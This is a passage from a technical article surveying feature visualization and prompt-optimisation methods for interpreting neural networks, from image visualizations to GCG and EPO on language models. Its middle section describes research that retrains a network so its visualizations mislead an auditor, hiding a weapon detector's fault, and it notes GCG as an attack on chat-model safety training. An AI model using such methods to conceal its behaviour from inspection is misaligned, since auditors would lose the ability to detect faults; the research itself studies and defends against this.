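They also found a way to do this without a classifier. Optimised images usually activate a unit far more than photographs do, so the researchers added units to a layer of ResNet-50 that stay at zero on photographs but dominate at higher activations. All 512 visualisations for the layer then looked nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

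Both methods require access to the network, and someone who inspects its structure could find the extra parts. Geirhos et al. present them mainly as proof that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to its behaviour on photographs.

#### How an unaltered network processes the two kinds of image

To see whether something similar happens in ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unaltered Inception V1 processes photographs and optimised images. If an optimised image of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat, in the intermediate layers as well as the last one.

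For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the units' activations for two images. They scaled it so that two photographs from the same category score 1 on average and two from different categories score 0. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between two cat photographs, 0.2 between photographs of a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.23 between a cat photograph and an optimised cat image. The optimised image then scores (0.23 − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0.2) = 0.1.

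Through the first two thirds of the network, optimised images scored close to 0, meaning that an optimised cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of flowers or pizza do. The similarity rose only in the last third, where some rise is expected because the search maximises a value computed from the last layers. Similar activations in those layers can also arise along different paths through the network.

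The low scores in early layers may be harmless, since an optimised cat can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right shapes. But the scores were also low in middle layers, where researchers usually interpret units as detecting parts of objects. This is strong evidence that the optimised images do not show how this network processes photographs. The main experiment used only one network and one method, so other methods may do better. Geirhos and his co-authors recommend that anyone who proposes a new method run this check, which can give reason to doubt a method but cannot prove it reliable.

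A search can also stay closer to the inputs a network normally receives. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* adapts feature visualization to latent diffusion models, image generators that remove noise from a compressed image in many steps. Each step is designed for a certain amount of noise, so the search adds that amount to the image it is optimising. The search can also start from an image produced by steering rather than pure noise.

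Such constraints make it harder to separate features that occur together. If a search must produce images with the statistics of photographs, dog eyes will again tend to appear with dog faces. A loosely constrained search can separate them, but it is more likely to produce an input that reveals little about how the network responds to photographs.

### What the maximum reveals about other inputs

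Even if a search finds the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, those images and activations may not be enough to predict how the unit responds to other images. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of two pixel values between 0 and 1, with positive weights that sum to 1. Its highest activation is 1, on the image (1, 1), and its lowest is 0, on (0, 0). On (1, 0), the activation equals the first weight, which could be 0.9 or 0.1 without changing either extreme.

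Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. They imagine a user who knows the inputs with the highest and lowest activation, f_max and f_min, as well as the two values, and has any fixed rule for predicting the activation on other inputs. Always guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min)/2

The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any unit, there is another with the same two extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least this much on some input. This holds even if the user knows the network was trained to fit data. The user can't even be sure of telling whether an input's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

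To predict a unit's activation reliably, the user must know much more about the unit. If the activation is a straight-line function of a single number, the two extremes determine it. If the user knows that the activation changes very slowly with the input, they can at least tell which extreme the activation is closer to.

The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees. People can still do well on average, as they did in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues (82%), because they also know a lot about pictures and can guess which ones share a feature. The theorem gives no reason to prefer photographs, since the top nine photographs also give a unit's activation at only a few points. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images are useful for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and recommend always combining them with other methods, including dataset examples.

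### Retraining a network to show a chosen picture

In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) altered a network's visualizations by retraining its existing weights, without adding any parts, so that gradient ascent ends on a picture they chose.

Let q be the image in whatever numbers the search adjusts, such as pixels or Fourier coefficients, and let q* be the chosen picture. For images along the path from the usual starting noise to q*, they train the unit towards the activation

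f(q) = C − (γ/2)‖q* − q‖²

The activation then forms a smooth hill with its peak at the chosen picture, q*. Its gradient, γ(q* − q), always points towards q*. Each step of gradient ascent with step size η multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηγ. If ηγ is 0.1, about 0.5% of the distance is left after 50 steps.

Another term in the training loss penalises changes to the layer's activations on real photographs. For large datasets, using between 0.1% and 10% of the images was enough to preserve those activations. The attack can change the search's result without changing these activations much because the search passes through images that are unlike photographs. The convergence proof covers only plain gradient ascent, but the attack also worked against searches that use Fourier coefficients and random transformations.

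One experiment targeted the neuron for wolf spiders in ResNet-50, and the chosen picture showed a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The researchers varied α, the weight on preserving the original activations, and used CLIP to measure how closely the optimised image resembled the chosen picture.

| α | Classification accuracy | Similarity to the Dalmatian picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.1% | 0.53 |
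| 0.90 | 76.1% | 0.53 |
| 0.64 | 75.1% | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 71.5% | 0.72 |
| 0.30 | 52.1% | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 0.54 |

At α = 0.64, the network's accuracy fell by one percentage point, and the neuron distinguished wolf spiders from other images as well as before. The neuron's optimised image had a Dalmatian's eyes and spotted fur and the ball's green colour, but not the layout of the chosen picture. Very low values of α ruined the classifier without making the attack more successful.

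Larger networks were easier to manipulate. Across 16 networks trained on small images, the accuracy lost to manipulation ranged from 51 percentage points in the smallest to about 2 in the largest. Larger networks also reproduced the chosen picture more closely. Natural photographs worked better as chosen pictures than images unlike the training data.

#### Hiding a feature from an auditor

Bareeva and colleagues also show how the attack could conceal a fault. They built a weapon detector on top of CLIP and trained it to label assault rifles as harmless. An auditor might discover this by finding a direction for assault rifles inside the model, visualising it and noticing that it pushes the output towards "no weapon". After the attack, the visualisation for that direction looked like a gentoo penguin. The detector still labelled every assault rifle as harmless, and its accuracy on other weapons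 fell only from 99.3% to 98.0%.

An auditor could still detect the deception using real photographs, because the attack preserves activations on them. About 91 of the top 100 photographs for the direction were the same before and after the attack, and none showed a gentoo penguin. For the wolf spider neuron, about 72 of the top 100 were the same, but a photograph of a Dalmatian ranked first, so an auditor who looked only at the top photograph would have been misled.

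Starting the search somewhere unexpected might also help, because the attacker has to know roughly where the search begins. Constraining the image more strongly may not be enough, since early results suggest the attack also works against MACO.

*Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) shows that someone who can alter a network can manipulate both its optimised images and its top dataset examples, so photographs are not a complete defence either. Changing the top photographs, however, requires changing the unit's activations on photographs. The new top photographs do activate the altered unit strongly, but they may be a poor guide to what else activates it.

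## Why gradient ascent fails on text

Any small change to an image gives another image, but a small step from a token's embedding usually lands on a point that belongs to no token. The result is then no longer text, even if the step raises the activation.

A program could ignore this during the search and look for the nearest token at the end. Suppose a model has only three tokens, with embeddings −1, 0 and 1, and the target is

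f(e) = max(0, e − 2)

The slope is zero below 2, so a search that starts at a token never moves. A search that starts at 2.5 keeps increasing e for as long as it runs. If it stops at e = 5, the activation is 3, but the nearest token is at 1, where the activation is 0. The other two tokens also give 0, so no text can produce the activation that the search found.

Researchers have tried several ways to close this gap between optimised embeddings and real tokens. The methods differ mainly in how early in the search they use real tokens.

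### Snapping to the nearest token

The simplest method runs gradient ascent freely on the embeddings, as if they were pixels, and then replaces each one with the nearest token. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried this on a small model of image captions. The optimised embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the closest real word, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. Once replaced with real words, they activated the neurons less strongly than phrases taken from a collection of captions.

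Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues measured the gap on a larger scale in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023). BERT is a language model that Google published in 2018, and the version they used has 12 layers, each with 768 neurons at every position in the text. They picked 77 neurons at random from each layer, 924 in total, or about a tenth of those at one position. Their method, which they call feature textualization, optimised a single word for each neuron over 5,000 steps, placing it between BERT's fixed start and end markers and not requiring it to be a real word. They also tried all 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary to find the real word that activated each neuron most.

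| Average over 924 neurons | Optimised embedding | Best real word |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Similarity to the closest word | 0.124 | 1 |
| Length of the embedding | 21.8 | 16.9 |

The optimised embeddings activated the neurons 33 times as strongly as the best words. They were only 1.3 times as long, so the search had mostly changed the embedding's direction rather than its length. For 99.7% of the neurons, the word closest to the optimised embedding was not the most activating one, so snapping to it would have returned the wrong word.

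A similarity of 0.124 is very low for BERT, where "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". If BERT's 30,522 embeddings were spread evenly over all directions in their 768-dimensional space, a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.14 to the closest one. They are not spread evenly, so this comparison is rough, but the optimised embeddings seem to be about as unrelated to words as random directions are.

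Even an embedding very close to a token can behave quite differently from it. Each token has a region of points that are closer to it than to any other token, and every point in that region snaps to the same token. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, used these regions to hide what a prompt does. They optimised soft prompts, which are lists of embeddings that need not belong to any tokens, to make GPT-2 Large classify texts. At the same time, they pulled each soft prompt towards a chosen text by minimising

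task loss + γ × mean squared distance to the text's embeddings

The chosen texts were 62 sentences or instructions unrelated to the task. On four of the five tasks, the snapped prompts overlapped with the chosen texts by at least 94% on average, while accuracy fell by at most 2% relative to an unrestricted soft prompt. For example, one soft prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, even though it snapped exactly to an instruction about combining two facts. Soft prompts that snapped to a correct description of the task did no better on average than those that snapped to irrelevant text.

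The loss of accuracy was also smaller in larger models, falling from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that a deep network can turn small differences between inputs into very different outputs. They searched for misleading prompts on purpose, so an ordinary search might not end on one. But their experiment shows that the nearest text can't explain what an optimised embedding does unless the model behaves the same way on that text.

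### Mixing tokens

Instead of moving embeddings freely, a program can restrict the search to mixtures of real tokens. It gives every token v a score xᵥ, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and feeds the network the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings, Eᵥ:

πᵥ = exp(xᵥ) / Σ exp(x_w),  e = Σ πᵥEᵥ

The softmax function converts the tokens' scores into weights. Gradient ascent changes the scores, and at the end the program picks the token with the largest weight. Poerner and colleagues also tried weights without the softmax, but these can become very large or negative, so the input again does not resemble any token.

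With tokens at −1, 0 and 1, every mixture lies between −1 and 1, so the search can no longer reach 5. But it can still end at a point between tokens. If the target is 4e(1 − e), an equal mixture of tokens 0 and 1 lies at 0.5 and has an activation of 1, while either token alone gives 0.

A mixture can also have the same embedding as a token it doesn't contain. If three tokens have the embeddings −1, 0 and 1, an equal mixture of the first and last has the embedding 0. If the token at 0 activates a neuron strongly, the search can reach that activation without giving that token any weight, and then pick the token at −1 or 1 when it has to choose a single token. In BERT, 30,522 token weights determine an embedding of 768 numbers, so many different mixtures have the same embedding.

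#### The Gumbel-softmax

The Gumbel-softmax method pushes the mixture towards a single token as the search goes on. It adds random noise g to the logarithms of the weights and divides by a temperature τ before applying the softmax again:

p = softmax((log π + g)/τ),  gᵥ = −log(−log uᵥ)

Each uᵥ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Without noise, a temperature of 1 leaves these weights unchanged, while a temperature of 0.1 changes them to 0.98 and 0.02. If the noise is 0.2 for the first token and 1.0 for the second, the second token's weight becomes 0.60 at a temperature of 1 and 0.98 at 0.1. The noise formula gives the first token the larger weight in 60% of draws and the second in 40%, so the search tries tokens in proportion to their original weights.

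The search starts at a high temperature, where the gradient carries information about many tokens at once, then slowly lowers the temperature until nearly all the weight at each position falls on one token. At low temperatures the network rarely receives a point halfway between tokens, so the search gains little if such points produce a high activation.

Poerner and colleagues tested all four options on Imaginet, a model with two small recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. One network predicts the next word of an image caption, and the other predicts features of the picture. The training data contained 566,435 captions. They searched for inputs that strongly activate 160 random neurons in the output layers and groups of neurons in the hidden layers. Only the Gumbel-softmax produced inputs with higher activations than the best phrases in the captions, and it did so in both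 networks and both kinds of layer (p < 0.001 in each case).

| Neuron | Best phrase from the captions | Activation | Gumbel-softmax input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture network, 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.44 | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.46 |
| Next word "race" | finish line at a horse | 9.45 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.32 |
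| Next word "left" | a giraffe looks to its | 10.64 | fest stares stares to their | 13.22 |

The optimised inputs are mostly ungrammatical, but they help explain the neurons. The caption phrase for "race" mentions only horses, while the optimised input shows that motorbikes matter too. Optimised inputs for the picture network rarely contain words such as "a" and "and", which suggests the network ignores them. The input for "left" keeps "to their", so the next-word network seems to use some grammar.

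The output neurons were unusually convenient targets. Each one in the next-word network computes the score of a single word, so its meaning is clear before the search begins. The method also worked on groups of hidden neurons, which are less obvious targets, but the neurons in each group had similar activation patterns.

### Gumbel-softmax on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, applied the Gumbel-softmax to BERT. They started each search from one of the ten sentences in a large collection that most activated the chosen neuron, then changed one word or several. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but many other runs ended below the activation of the starting sentence. Changing one word worked more often than changing a whole sentence, but was still unreliable.

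Bäuerle and Wexler plotted the neuron's activation at each step of a run, both on the mixture and on real text made from the highest-weighted tokens. At high temperatures, the mixture could activate the neuron strongly when the real text did not. As the temperature fell, the two curves came closer together, as intended, but by then the search might already have discarded the best tokens.

In one case, the researchers tried every word in the vocabulary and found that "hands" was the best for a particular position. The search gave "hands" a very low weight early on and could not return to it. It ended up choosing between the word pieces "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly. None of the tokens with high weights in the mixture were among the most activating words. The mixture may have approximated a useful embedding without containing a useful token, just as an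 equal mixture of −1 and 1 gives 0 without containing 0.

Bäuerle and Wexler also suspect that some neurons respond to one token but not to others with similar embeddings. The word "for" strongly activated one neuron, but the words with the most similar embeddings did not, and none of them was among the neuron's 30 most activating words. A gradient helps little in finding such a word, because the activation barely rises until the optimised embedding is very close to the word's own.

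The same method worked better when Bäuerle and Wexler used it to reproduce a whole layer's activations. They saved the layer's activations for a sentence, started from a random sentence of the same length, and minimised the difference between its activations and the saved ones. The search recovered much of the original sentence, especially from early layers. From later layers it sometimes returned related words, such as "interests" for "duties" and "venues" for "sites". Bäuerle and Wexler conclude that their approach has no major conceptual flaw. However, a whole layer gives the gradient much more information than a single neuron does.

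### Returning to real tokens at every step

The program can also snap to real tokens throughout the search. In the simplest version, it takes a gradient step from the current token, then snaps to the nearest token. If the slope at token 0 is 3 and the step size is 0.1, the embedding moves to 0.3 and snaps back to 0, and every later step repeats this. A larger step size can prevent this but may jump past good tokens.

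Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced a method called PEZ that remembers these small steps. It keeps a continuous embedding c alongside the nearest token t, computes the gradient at t and applies it to c:

t = nearest token to c

c ← c + η∇f(t)

In the example, c moves from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.6, where the nearest token changes from 0 to 1. The network only receives real tokens, so the search can't exploit high activations at points that aren't tokens. But the gradient at a token still describes the effect of small changes, not of replacing the token with another. With the target 4e(1 − e) and a step size of 0.1, c moves from 0 to 0.4 and then alternates between 0.8 and 0.4. The search therefore switches between tokens 1 and 0 forever, and both have an activation of 0.

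Wen and colleagues tested PEZ on classification tasks rather than single neurons. They optimised prompts for GPT-2 Large to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed template only | 80.8% |
| Snap to the nearest token after each step | 87.6% |
| PEZ | 88.1% |
| Soft prompt, never snapped | 93.4% |

PEZ kept a little over half of the soft prompt's gain, but it was hardly better than the simpler method. Its advantage was clearer when the researchers moved the prompts to larger models. The remaining gap of about five percentage points comes partly from the restriction to real tokens and partly from the search. Nobody knows how much comes from each, because nobody knows how accurate the best real prompt would be.

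Soft prompts can lose their advantage outside the setting used to optimise them. Wen and colleagues also used CLIP, which compares images with captions, to find prompts that describe a given picture. They then gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion, an image generator with the same text encoder. For one collection of pictures, the images generated from PEZ prompts had a similarity of 0.70 to the originals, compared with 0.41 for soft prompts.

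### Continuous search on newer models

Mixtures of tokens can work on some large models, despite the difficulties with BERT. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) used them to recover an unknown prompt from a model's output scores. Its method, SODA, optimises softmax weights without the Gumbel noise. It repeatedly shrinks the scores behind the weights towards zero, which makes it easier for a token with a low weight to regain weight. It also periodically restarts from random scores. At every step it runs the model on the real tokens with the highest weights and stops if they reproduce the known output.

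The researchers tested SODA on prompts made of random tokens. The table gives the share that it recovered exactly.

| Model | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 33 million weights | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0% |

On the smallest model, SODA recovered about four times as many prompts as the next-best method. The other methods tested included PEZ and GCG, which searches by swapping tokens directly. So a continuous search can find real text in models much larger than BERT, at least when the text is short.

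SODA also had a much more informative target than a single activation. In a test by Skapars and colleagues on prompts of fewer than four tokens, it recovered 99.9% of the prompts when given the scores of all 50,257 possible next tokens, 34.7% when given only the ten highest scores, and 0.7% when given only the chosen next token. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because many prompts lead to the same next token. Activation maximization doesn't need to recover a particular prompt, but it has only one number to guide the search.

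*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares soft and real tokens in a search for a prompt suffix that moves a model's activations towards a pattern that makes it answer in German. With 20 soft tokens and 150 steps, the suffix worked on 29 of 30 prompts in Gemma 2 2B and on 28 of 30 in Qwen3-1.7B. The search over real tokens did worse, and the paper identifies the restriction to real tokens as a limitation. Doubling the strength of the target pattern reduced success in Qwen3 to 21 of 30, because the model often produced no text. The researchers suspect that the activations had become too extreme for the model to process. A soft suffix can show that a target is reachable inside the model, but nobody could type it as a prompt.

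*Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) uses a mixture of tokens to search for a label, such as "animal", that lets a language model predict where a feature will be active. The label describes the feature but need not activate it.

### Whether the neurons are to blame

Baeumel and colleagues offer a different explanation for the failures on BERT. They argue that single neurons don't encode words, because the best word reaches only about 3% of the activation that an optimised embedding does. But a neuron can respond to exactly one word and still show such a gap. With tokens at −1, 0 and 1, take the target

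f(e) = 10 × max(0, e − 0.9)

Token 1 gives an activation of 1 and the other tokens give 0, so the neuron distinguishes token 1 perfectly from the rest. At e = 5, however, the activation is 41, and token 1 reaches only 2.4% of that. In BERT, the search mostly changed the embedding's direction instead of its length, but activations far from all the tokens still don't show how well a neuron distinguishes between them. Baeumel and colleagues mention that their unrestricted search may have found adversarial inputs, like the noisy images that plain gradient ascent produces.

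Their experiment with groups of neurons seems at first to support their explanation. For each of 100 words, they selected the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's highest activation on any word, and optimised an embedding to maximise the group's average activation. With groups of 10 neurons, the embedding was never closest to the original word. It was closest to that word in 48% of cases with 100 neurons and 67% with 250. With 450 neurons, the embedding activated the group only 1.7 times as strongly as the word did.

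This could mean that BERT uses a few hundred neurons together to encode a word. But a larger group also restricts the embedding more, because one direction has to activate all its neurons at once. The researchers chose each group by its response to the word, so the search may recover the word even if the group has no special role in encoding it. They acknowledge that this selection may look circular.

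In the clearer "hands" example, trying every word found a strongly activating one that the Gumbel-softmax search had missed. That search failed whether or not the neuron had a single clear meaning. Thompson and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the step from optimised embeddings back to tokens. Their own search swaps real tokens throughout, and it found strongly activating prompts for single neurons in Pythia-12B, a much larger model than BERT. Those neurons probably respond to several unrelated things too.

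The search remains hard even when the target is clearer. Cardoso and colleagues searched for inputs that activate SAE latents, which tend to match single features better than neurons do, and compared only methods that choose real tokens. Searches for the same latent often ended at very different activations, depending on where they started.

Gradient ascent therefore seems to fail to find activating text mainly because it follows activations at points where there are no tokens. Untidy neurons probably add to the problem when their best words are scattered among neighbours that don't activate them, as "for" was. They also make the results harder to interpret, since even the best possible prompt may show only one of several things a neuron responds to. Running the same mixture search on neurons and SAE latents from one model would help measure how much each problem contributes.

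## Gradient-guided token swaps

A discrete search works only with real text. It swaps one token in a prompt for another, then runs the model to see whether the activation has risen. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 12-token prompt allows about 600,000 single swaps, and testing them all would take that many forward passes per step. Most discrete searches therefore use the gradient at the current prompt to guess which swaps are worth testing.

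### Estimating the effect of a swap

Let a be the token now at some position, with embedding e_a, and let g be the gradient of the target f with respect to that embedding. A small change d to the embedding changes the activation by about d·g. Swapping a for another token b changes the embedding by e_b − e_a, which gives the estimate

f(b) − f(a) ≈ (e_b − e_a)·g

This is a first-order estimate, meaning it uses only the slope at the current token and assumes the slope stays constant up to the new token.

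Suppose the current token is "cat", with embedding (0.9, 0.1), and the gradient is (−1, 2). Swapping to "dog", at (0.7, 0.3), changes the embedding by (−0.2, 0.2), so the estimate is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Swapping to "car", at (0.1, 0.8), gives 0.8 + 1.4 = 2.2, so "car" looks like the better swap.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced the estimate as a way to fool text classifiers by changing single characters. In one news item, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved the classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech". They wrote each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character itself is 1 and all the others are 0. Changing a to b then subtracts 1 from entry a and adds 1 to entry b, and the slope along that change is

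∂f/∂x_b − ∂f/∂x_a

For tokens, this is the same estimate as before. Looking up a token's embedding in a table has no gradient, but Cardoso and colleagues explain that multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives the same embedding and is differentiable. This product is the sum of every token's embedding weighted by its entry in the vector, so the slope for token v is e_v·g. In the example, "cat" scores −0.7, "dog" −0.1 and "car" 1.5. Subtracting the "cat" score from the other two gives 0.6 and 2.2 again.

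A single backward pass gives the gradient at every position in the prompt. Multiplying these gradients by the embedding table scores all 600,000 swaps at once, in a grid with one row per position and one column per token. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) estimate that scoring all the tokens takes roughly as much compute as one forward and one backward pass.

### When the estimate picks the wrong token

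The slope at the current token can be a poor guide to what happens at a distant one. Take the target

f(e) = e₁e₂ + 0.1e₁

and suppose the current token is at (0, 0), where the activation is 0. The gradient is (e₂ + 0.1, e₁), which is (0.1, 0) at that point. There are two candidates, B at (2, 0) and C at (1, 1).

| Candidate | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| B = (2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
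| C = (1, 1) | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The estimate ranks B first, although C raises the activation more than five times as much. The product e₁e₂ grows only when both numbers grow, and at (0, 0) its slope is zero in both directions. A neuron that responds to a combination of properties, such as a word being both French and a verb, could behave like this.

The same method ranks B and C correctly when it starts from a different token. At (1, 0) the gradient is (0.1, 1), and the estimated changes of 0.1 for B and 1.0 for C are both exact. The token already in the prompt therefore affects which swaps look promising.

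One remedy is to compute the gradient in several places. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) describes a search called ARCA, which averages the estimates from random tokens instead of relying on the current one. Averaging the gradients at (0, 0), B and C gives (0.43, 1). B then scores 0.87 and C scores 1.43, so C ranks first. The paper conjectures that averaging helps because it makes the estimate less variable and a better fit over long distances.

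Another remedy is to use the estimate only to make a shortlist. Shin and colleagues take the k tokens with the highest estimates at one position, run the model on each, and keep the token with the best measured result. In the example, a shortlist of one contains only B, but a shortlist of two also contains C, and running the model on both shows that C is better.

AutoPrompt used this search to find out what language models already know. The researchers added a few searched words and a blank to a film review, then used the word the model put in the blank to classify the review as positive or negative. With BERT, the searched words classified 82.3% of the reviews correctly, compared with 63.2% for a prompt the researchers had written by hand. With RoBERTa, the figures were 91.4% and 85.2%. The best words for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which a person would be unlikely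 to think of.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

GCG, which its inventors first published as an attack on the safety training of chat models, makes a shortlist at every position and then tests a random sample of the swaps. Applied to a neuron or latent, it works as follows:

1. Start with a prompt, usually of random tokens.
2. Run the model forward and backward on the prompt to score every token at every position.
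3. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the highest scores.
4. Make a batch of new prompts. Each is a copy of the current prompt with one swap, at a random position, to a random token from that position's shortlist.
5. Run the model on all the new prompts and measure the target's activation on each.
6. Keep the new prompt with the highest activation and go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

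A "coordinate" here is one position in the prompt, and the search is "greedy" because it keeps the best prompt in each round without planning ahead. Step 6 chooses only among the new prompts, so the activation can fall between rounds if every tested swap lowers it. A program should therefore also record the best prompt found so far.

The random sampling in step 4 is a compromise. With 12 positions and k = 512, the shortlists contain 6,144 swaps, about 1% of all possible swaps, and testing them all in every round would be slow. Testing only the highest-scoring few would rely too much on an estimate that is noisy in practice. But if the program tests 32 swaps at random, a particular good swap has only about a 0.5% chance of being among them.

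With k = 32, the shortlists contain 384 swaps and the chance rises to 8%, provided the good swap scores high enough to make the shortlist. In Thompson and colleagues' rough experience, a smaller k makes the search settle faster but on much less fluent prompts. They used 32 for attacks and 512 for neurons, and suggest that it would be best to start with a small k and increase it during the run.

GCG does not favour natural text, so the prompts it finds usually mix several languages with punctuation and word fragments. This makes it hard to tell what a neuron is responding to.

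### Searching for fluent prompts too

EPO, the extension of GCG by Thompson and colleagues, subtracts a penalty for unnatural text from the activation. For a prompt t of n tokens, it maximises

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λH(t),  H(t) = −(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

H(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, and λ sets the weight on fluency. With λ = 0 and a single prompt, EPO is the same as GCG.

Here are two prompts that EPO found for one neuron in Pythia-12B, with their scores for two values of λ.

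| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 | 9.36 | 2.45 |
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |

The first prompt scores higher when λ is below about 0.66, and the second scores higher above that. A suitable value is hard to choose in advance because it depends on how fluent a prompt the researcher wants and on the target's scale. A penalty that matters for a neuron with activations near 4 would hardly matter for one with activations near 400. EPO avoids the choice by using eight values of λ at once, from 0.1 to 10, each nearly twice the one before. The first prompt scores higher at the three smallest values, and the second at the other five.

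#### The algorithm

With the settings that Thompson and colleagues used, EPO runs like this:

1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens each, one for every value of λ.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the whole score, including the fluency penalty, and shortlist 512 tokens at every position.
3. From each prompt, make 32 new ones by random swaps from the shortlists, as in GCG. This gives 256 new prompts.
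4. Run the model on all 256 and record the activation and cross-entropy of each.
5. For each value of λ, pick the new prompt with the highest score. These eight picks replace the old prompts.
6. After every 30 rounds, restart. Draw a value of λ at random between 0.667 and 6, keep the prompt that scores best with it, and discard the others.
7. Stop after 300 rounds.

Step 5 selects a prompt for each value of λ from all 256 new prompts, including those derived from another value's prompt. If the search for fluent text finds a phrase that activates the neuron strongly, the search for high activation can use it immediately. The same prompt can also be selected for several values of λ. When the researchers required eight different prompts, the results were substantially worse.

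The restarts are there because EPO and GCG often end on local maxima. A restart discards seven prompts, so the results are worse at first, but within about ten rounds the new prompts are typically much better than the old ones at every level of fluency. The range from 0.667 to 6 favours keeping a fluent prompt. Of the two prompts in the table, a restart would always keep the second, though its lead would be very small at the lower end of the range.

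A run produces a set of prompts called a Pareto frontier. A prompt is on the frontier if no other prompt found scores higher on activation or fluency without scoring lower on the other. The prompts range from natural text to gibberish, and the researcher can choose how much fluency to trade for activation.

#### Estimating the change in fluency

Swapping a token affects cross-entropy in two ways. The new token has its own probability given the text before it, and it changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. The gradient with respect to the input embedding captures only the second effect, because the first depends on the token as a prediction target rather than as an input. ARCA therefore computes the first effect exactly, which takes little compute because one forward pass gives the probability of every possible token at a position.

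EPO takes one gradient of activation and fluency together. Thompson and colleagues think handling fluency separately in the shortlist would probably be more reliable, but they wanted to avoid another setting to tune. The exact measurements in step 4 correct errors in the estimate for tested swaps, but not for swaps that never reach the shortlist.

Fluency can be measured with a different model from the one under study, as long as both split text into the same tokens. Larger models produced prompts that people found easier to understand. In the published experiments, Pythia-12B was both the model under study and the one used to measure fluency.

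### What EPO found in Pythia-12B

The results for the next word "dog" are the easiest to follow. The gap in the table is the score of "dog" minus that of the highest-scoring alternative, so the model predicts "dog" when the gap is positive.

| Prompt | Gap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 72 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 0.97 | 91 |
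| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 208 |
| canine not running and shown by 1. >The | 3.59 | 341 |

The first two rows differ by one swap, "a" to "your", which makes "dog" the most likely next word and reduces fluency only slightly. For comparison, a perplexity of 121 is one standard deviation above the average for ordinary 12-token excerpts. The word "canine" got around the ban on "dog" in the prompt. The largest gap in the runs was 4.62, on a prompt of mostly broken fragments with a perplexity of 18,840.

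Thompson and colleagues then ran EPO once on each of six neurons, without picking neurons that looked promising. A neuron in layer 27 had an activation of −0.11 on "wont get it. I think Jace is the best." Replacing the final full stop with the fragment "m" raised the activation to 2.27, while perplexity rose only from 25 to 29. It isn't obvious what the neuron represents, but perhaps it responds to the start of a longer word after "best".

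To see which tokens in a prompt mattered, they used the gradient shortlist again, trying 32 replacements at each position and recording the highest and lowest resulting activations. If even the highest is far below the original activation, the neuron depends on that exact token. If only the lowest is, many other tokens would work equally well. A neuron in layer 2 depended on the last few tokens of its prompt, while one in layer 17 depended on words much earlier in the text.

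EPO also works on directions that have no known meaning. The researchers picked 50 random directions in each of seven layers and compared the values EPO reached with those from 1,024 random prompts. EPO moved the activations far along these directions in every layer, though less far in the middle ones. If the values for random prompts follow a bell curve, reaching 7.5 standard deviations above the average by chance would take more than a trillion prompts.

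#### The neuron for examples

Thompson and colleagues most closely studied neuron 5 in layer 10, which responds to phrases such as "for example" at activations above 5.

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| Cookies are for your domain or path. ex. if | 6.29 | 3.49 |
| company-phone-number,email-address Exsample | 5.04 | 3.89 |
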